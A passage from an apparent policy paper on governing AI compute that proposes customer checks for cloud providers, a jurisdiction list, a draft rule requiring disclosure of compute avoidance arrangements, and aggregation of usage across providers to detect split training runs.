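If B is a listed jurisdiction and Ferrant's subsidiary names only B on the form, the provider asks the four questions. The subsidiary says ten engineers in B will run the project. But the first payment comes from the parent's account in A, and in the second week three quarters of the logins also come from A. The provider suspends access until it has either a corrected form that names both countries or a documented explanation.

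The login records matter because a check at the start is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks "medium" for effectiveness and warn that exporters can use them only to screen buyers before a sale. A cloud provider, unlike an exporter, still controls the chips, so it can compare the customer's answers with the logs throughout the run and switch off access if they conflict.

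### Listing jurisdictions by tests that others can check

Egan and Heim's draft treats a customer as higher-risk if it comes from a country on the FATF's list of high-risk jurisdictions. In August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The list concerns money laundering and terrorist financing, and it would have missed Indonesia, where INF Tech reportedly rented its chips. A compute regime needs its own list, with tests such as these:

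| A jurisdiction fails if | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| A local provider can legally rent out more than 750 H100s without identifying the final user | Read the law and attempt test purchases |
| Its authorities cannot name a local company's ultimate owner within 30 days of a foreign request | Count the requests and the answers |
| It does not pass on reports about customers with ties to other participating countries | Compare reports sent with reports received |
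| Its providers cannot account for at least 90% of the controlled chips delivered there | Compare export records with inventories |

A jurisdiction that fails any two checks would go on the list. The numbers are starting points for consultation, except for 750 H100s, which is roughly the limit in the US rule of November 2026.

The last test looks at what happens to the chips, whereas the OECD's tests for investment schemes did not look at what happened to bank accounts. Langenmayr and Zyska's deposit study moderately supports a test based on use, because the OECD applied the same tests to citizenship and residence schemes but the study found an effect only for citizenship schemes. Missing chips would not prove evasion, since some will be in warehouses or awaiting repair.

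The procedure needs as much care as the tests. The OECD did not publish its findings and largely did not explain removals from its list, which makes a strong case for a more open procedure. It is less certain that one would also catch more evaders, because nobody has measured how many the list caught.

The body that runs the list should send a jurisdiction its draft findings 60 days before listing it. It should then publish its findings on every jurisdiction it assessed, including those that passed. An independent panel would hear appeals and publish its reasons, and the listing would stay in force during an appeal. To leave the list, a jurisdiction would need six months of data showing that it had fixed the problem, not just a promise to fix it. The body should also repeat the whole assessment every year, since the OECD's list probably did not keep up with new schemes.

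Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the United States currently negotiates customer checks country by country or case by case instead, and that it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorised exports to certain Middle Eastern countries. Individual deals are quicker and can be stricter than a general list, but outsiders cannot tell whether two countries in the same position were treated the same.

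*Governing Through the Cloud* discusses a harsher penalty, under which countries that refused to supervise their providers would lose access to advanced chips. The drafter should keep that decision separate from the list. The body that runs the list can act on incomplete evidence if a listing only leads to four extra questions, but if a listing cuts off a country's chips, every listing will become a diplomatic dispute and the body will hesitate to add anybody.

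### A draft disclosure rule

Customer checks depend on what a provider can see. A disclosure rule brings in the people who plan the evasion, and it could be as short as this:

1. Anyone who designs, markets or helps to carry out a compute avoidance arrangement must disclose it to the authority. If nobody else has to disclose it, the customer must.
2. An arrangement is a compute avoidance arrangement if a reasonable professional who understood it would conclude that its design, marketing or effect is to prevent accurate reporting of who controls, directs or uses large-scale computing power, or how much they use, in a way that undermines the purpose of the reporting rules.
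3. An arrangement that meets this test must be disclosed in particular if it:
   - divides one training project among accounts, companies or providers so that no report shows its full size
   - uses one customer's name to rent computing power, or to train a model, for somebody whom the provider cannot identify
   - describes training as an exempt use, or alters it to look like one
4. Resellers, brokers and advisers must act on what they know and on what they would learn by doing their ordinary work properly. A reseller must also identify the final user of any order above 750 H100s.
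5. The deadline is seven days after a person first offers the arrangement or agrees to help with it, and in any case before the customer gains access.
6. The penalty is four times the fee or profit that the person expected from the arrangement, or USD 1 million if that is greater.

The second and third clauses follow the OECD's model disclosure rules, which combine hallmarks for known or likely avoidance methods with a general test for the rest, including a broker who advertises data centres outside the regime. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that this approach works is weak, because the small number of such disclosures in the EU could reflect either deterrence or a failure to report.

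British advisers complained that they could not always tell when an arrangement's effect made it disclosable. Advisers would have the same problem with computing power, because a company that uses three providers during a chip shortage divides its project just as a company avoiding the checks would. An exemption for customers who report their total computing use to the authority can solve most of this. An honest company loses little by reporting, and advisers would have reason to ask why a company refused.

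The duty on resellers is stricter than anything in the tax rules, which favour firms that know little about their clients. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar gap in chip exports, where Nvidia and server makers are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A reseller with a fixed duty to identify the final user cannot rely on ignorance. Advisers do not need the same duty, since many of them see only a small part of a transaction.

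Tax disclosure rules allow 30 days, which is nearly a third of a 100-day training run. Under the EU's 2026 proposal, an adviser would have 90 days from the first binding step. If the customer signed the contract on the day the run began, the disclosure could arrive ten days before the end. The argument for a short deadline rests on the length of a training run, and tax experience adds little except a warning that hurried reports may be incomplete. The authority could accept an outline within seven days and the remaining details within 30.

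The penalty has better support. The KPMG memo recommended not registering a tax shelter because the fine was much smaller than the fee. A penalty of four times the fee removes the average gain if the chance of discovery is one in four. Egan and Heim report that American regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A USD 500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also became more evasive, so the drafter should expect more splitting after the first fines.

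These are only two cases, but both suggest that firms respond to the penalties they expect. Egan and Heim also propose rewards for whistle-blowers, as the Tax Justice Network did for the CRS. Rewards may work better for computing power than for the CRS, because a large training run needs a team of engineers, any of whom could report it.

### Adding up use across providers

Neither the checks nor the disclosure rule would let a provider see what a customer rents elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes customer checks as technically straightforward at one provider but hard to coordinate between providers. Tax experience confirms the need for coordination, since a company could once keep USD 600,000 out of review by dividing it among three banks. The CRS offers no ready solution, because it never required banks to count a customer's balances at other banks.

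Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method. "Compute structuring" is their term for splitting or disguising work to avoid regulation. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each provider records the total operations, speed and internal network capacity of a customer's job. If any of the three exceeds a set level, the provider marks the job as possible training.
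2. Providers report these jobs to a central body under a code that identifies the customer.
3. The central body adds up jobs that follow one another, in case the customer is passing a half-trained model from one provider to the next.
4. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, in case they are parts of one run.
5. If the combined operations or speed exceed the legal threshold, an official inspects the customer.

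For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest that providers start marking jobs at 10²⁴. If a company split 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three providers, each would report 4 × 10²⁵, and the central body would find a total 20% above the legal threshold. To keep each account below 10²⁴, the company would need more than 120 accounts, each using fewer than about 290 H100s for 100 days.

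The limit on combined speed is at least as important as the one on operations. If the three jobs run at a steady rate, their total does not reach 10²⁶ until day 84, when the run is nearly over. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s in continuous use. The company has about 34,700, so the central body could flag it on the first day.

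Seferis and Fist do not test the method on real customers, and it depends on several assumptions, including that the central body can recognise the same customer in each report. If the company used three front companies, their codes would differ and the central body would not add their jobs together. The code should therefore belong to the ultimate parent, which is another reason to check ownership before giving access.

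Identifiers can fail to match even when customers give them honestly. EU tax authorities could automatically match only 67.9% of the taxpayer numbers in the account data they received in 2025. If a compute register did no better and the failures were independent, it would link all three of the company's reports only 31% of the time, and any two of them would total less than the threshold. Officials could trace the rest by hand if there were few large customers. It would be better to have the register issue the identifiers itself and to forbid providers to rent out large amounts of computing power to customers without one.

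Researchers disagree more about disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the method fails if customers can make training look like something else to each provider. Seferis and Fist anticipate this objection, arguing that a disguise can only add activity to a job, so the job's operations and speed will still exceed the levels. That is a good answer if officials are willing to inspect every large job, but less convincing if they want to leave alone the many companies that run finished models for their users, because they would then need to tell the two kinds of work apart. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy on prepared data, but *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who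 are trying to deceive them.

Better methods of splitting up training also threaten these checks. Seferis and Fist admit that their proposal would fail if developers could train the parts of a model separately with almost no exchange of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that new techniques already make splitting easier and that work on customer checks is not keeping pace. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how a well-funded developer could avoid a regime that requires reports of both large training runs and large clusters of chips, by training on many clusters too small to report and keeping quiet about the model.

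*Governing Through the Cloud* had treated splitting a training run among providers as less of a risk. It argued that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would have to split a run among more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set just above current models, and few companies can supply enough chips. But a run only 20% over the threshold can be split between two providers so that each part stays under it. The argument also gets weaker as the models in use move past the threshold, unless the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

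The drafter must also include companies that own their chips, or Ferrant could train half of its model on its own chips and half on rented ones. These companies would file the same reports on themselves. Because they have an obvious reason to understate their use, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests inspections and protection for whistle-blowers. Inspectors could also compare a company's reported figure with a register of chip sales.

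### Objections and replies

Customer checks for computing power could become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent USD 274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including USD 40.7 billion in the United States. They reply that only a handful of companies train models near the frontier, and that providers already hold most of the information. This is convincing for full checks at 10²⁶ operations, but less so at 10²⁴, where a customer with 290 chips would count. At the lower level, the drafter should therefore ask for only a code and a total, and require ownership records and answers to the four questions only from customers who are also from a listed jurisdiction or whose combined use is large.

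Enforcement also costs governments money. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the USD 450 million requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in the 2027 financial year would fully close its resource gap, and they suggest that accredited private auditors do some of the checking. Auditors may be reluctant to find fault with a provider that chooses and pays them, so the authority should assign the auditors and repeat some of their work.

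AI companies will object that their use of computing power is a trade secret. Cloud providers can calculate that use from the chips and hours on the bill, as Egan and Heim explain, without looking at the customer's code or data. This protects the model but not the company's plans, because a sudden increase in use may reveal that a new model is coming. Some cloud providers also develop AI models that compete with their customers'. These providers should send their reports to the authority and not to one another, which would reduce the risk of breaking competition law as well. If they have to compare customer lists directly, they could use private set intersection, a technique Egan and Heim suggest for finding the names that two lists have in common without revealing the others.

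*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks for cloud providers conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. A narrow regime would cover few individuals, since most large customers are companies, but the records Egan and Heim propose still include the home addresses and birth dates of owners and key staff. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. A cross-border regime therefore needs a treaty with enforceable limits on what each government may do with the data. The CRS is strong evidence that this is possible, since countries already exchange account data every year and must show that they can keep it confidential before they receive any.

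The objection that customers will move to providers outside the regime is the hardest to answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a country acting alone may lose business and drive the riskiest projects to places with less supervision. Experience with the CRS suggests that wide participation helps but that one large absentee can do a lot of damage, as the United States still does. But in computing, the United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips and can attach reporting duties to them wherever they go. No tax authority has comparable control over money. This answer to the objection holds only while customers cannot get good enough chips from other suppliers, so the drafter should use that time to bring other countries into the regime.
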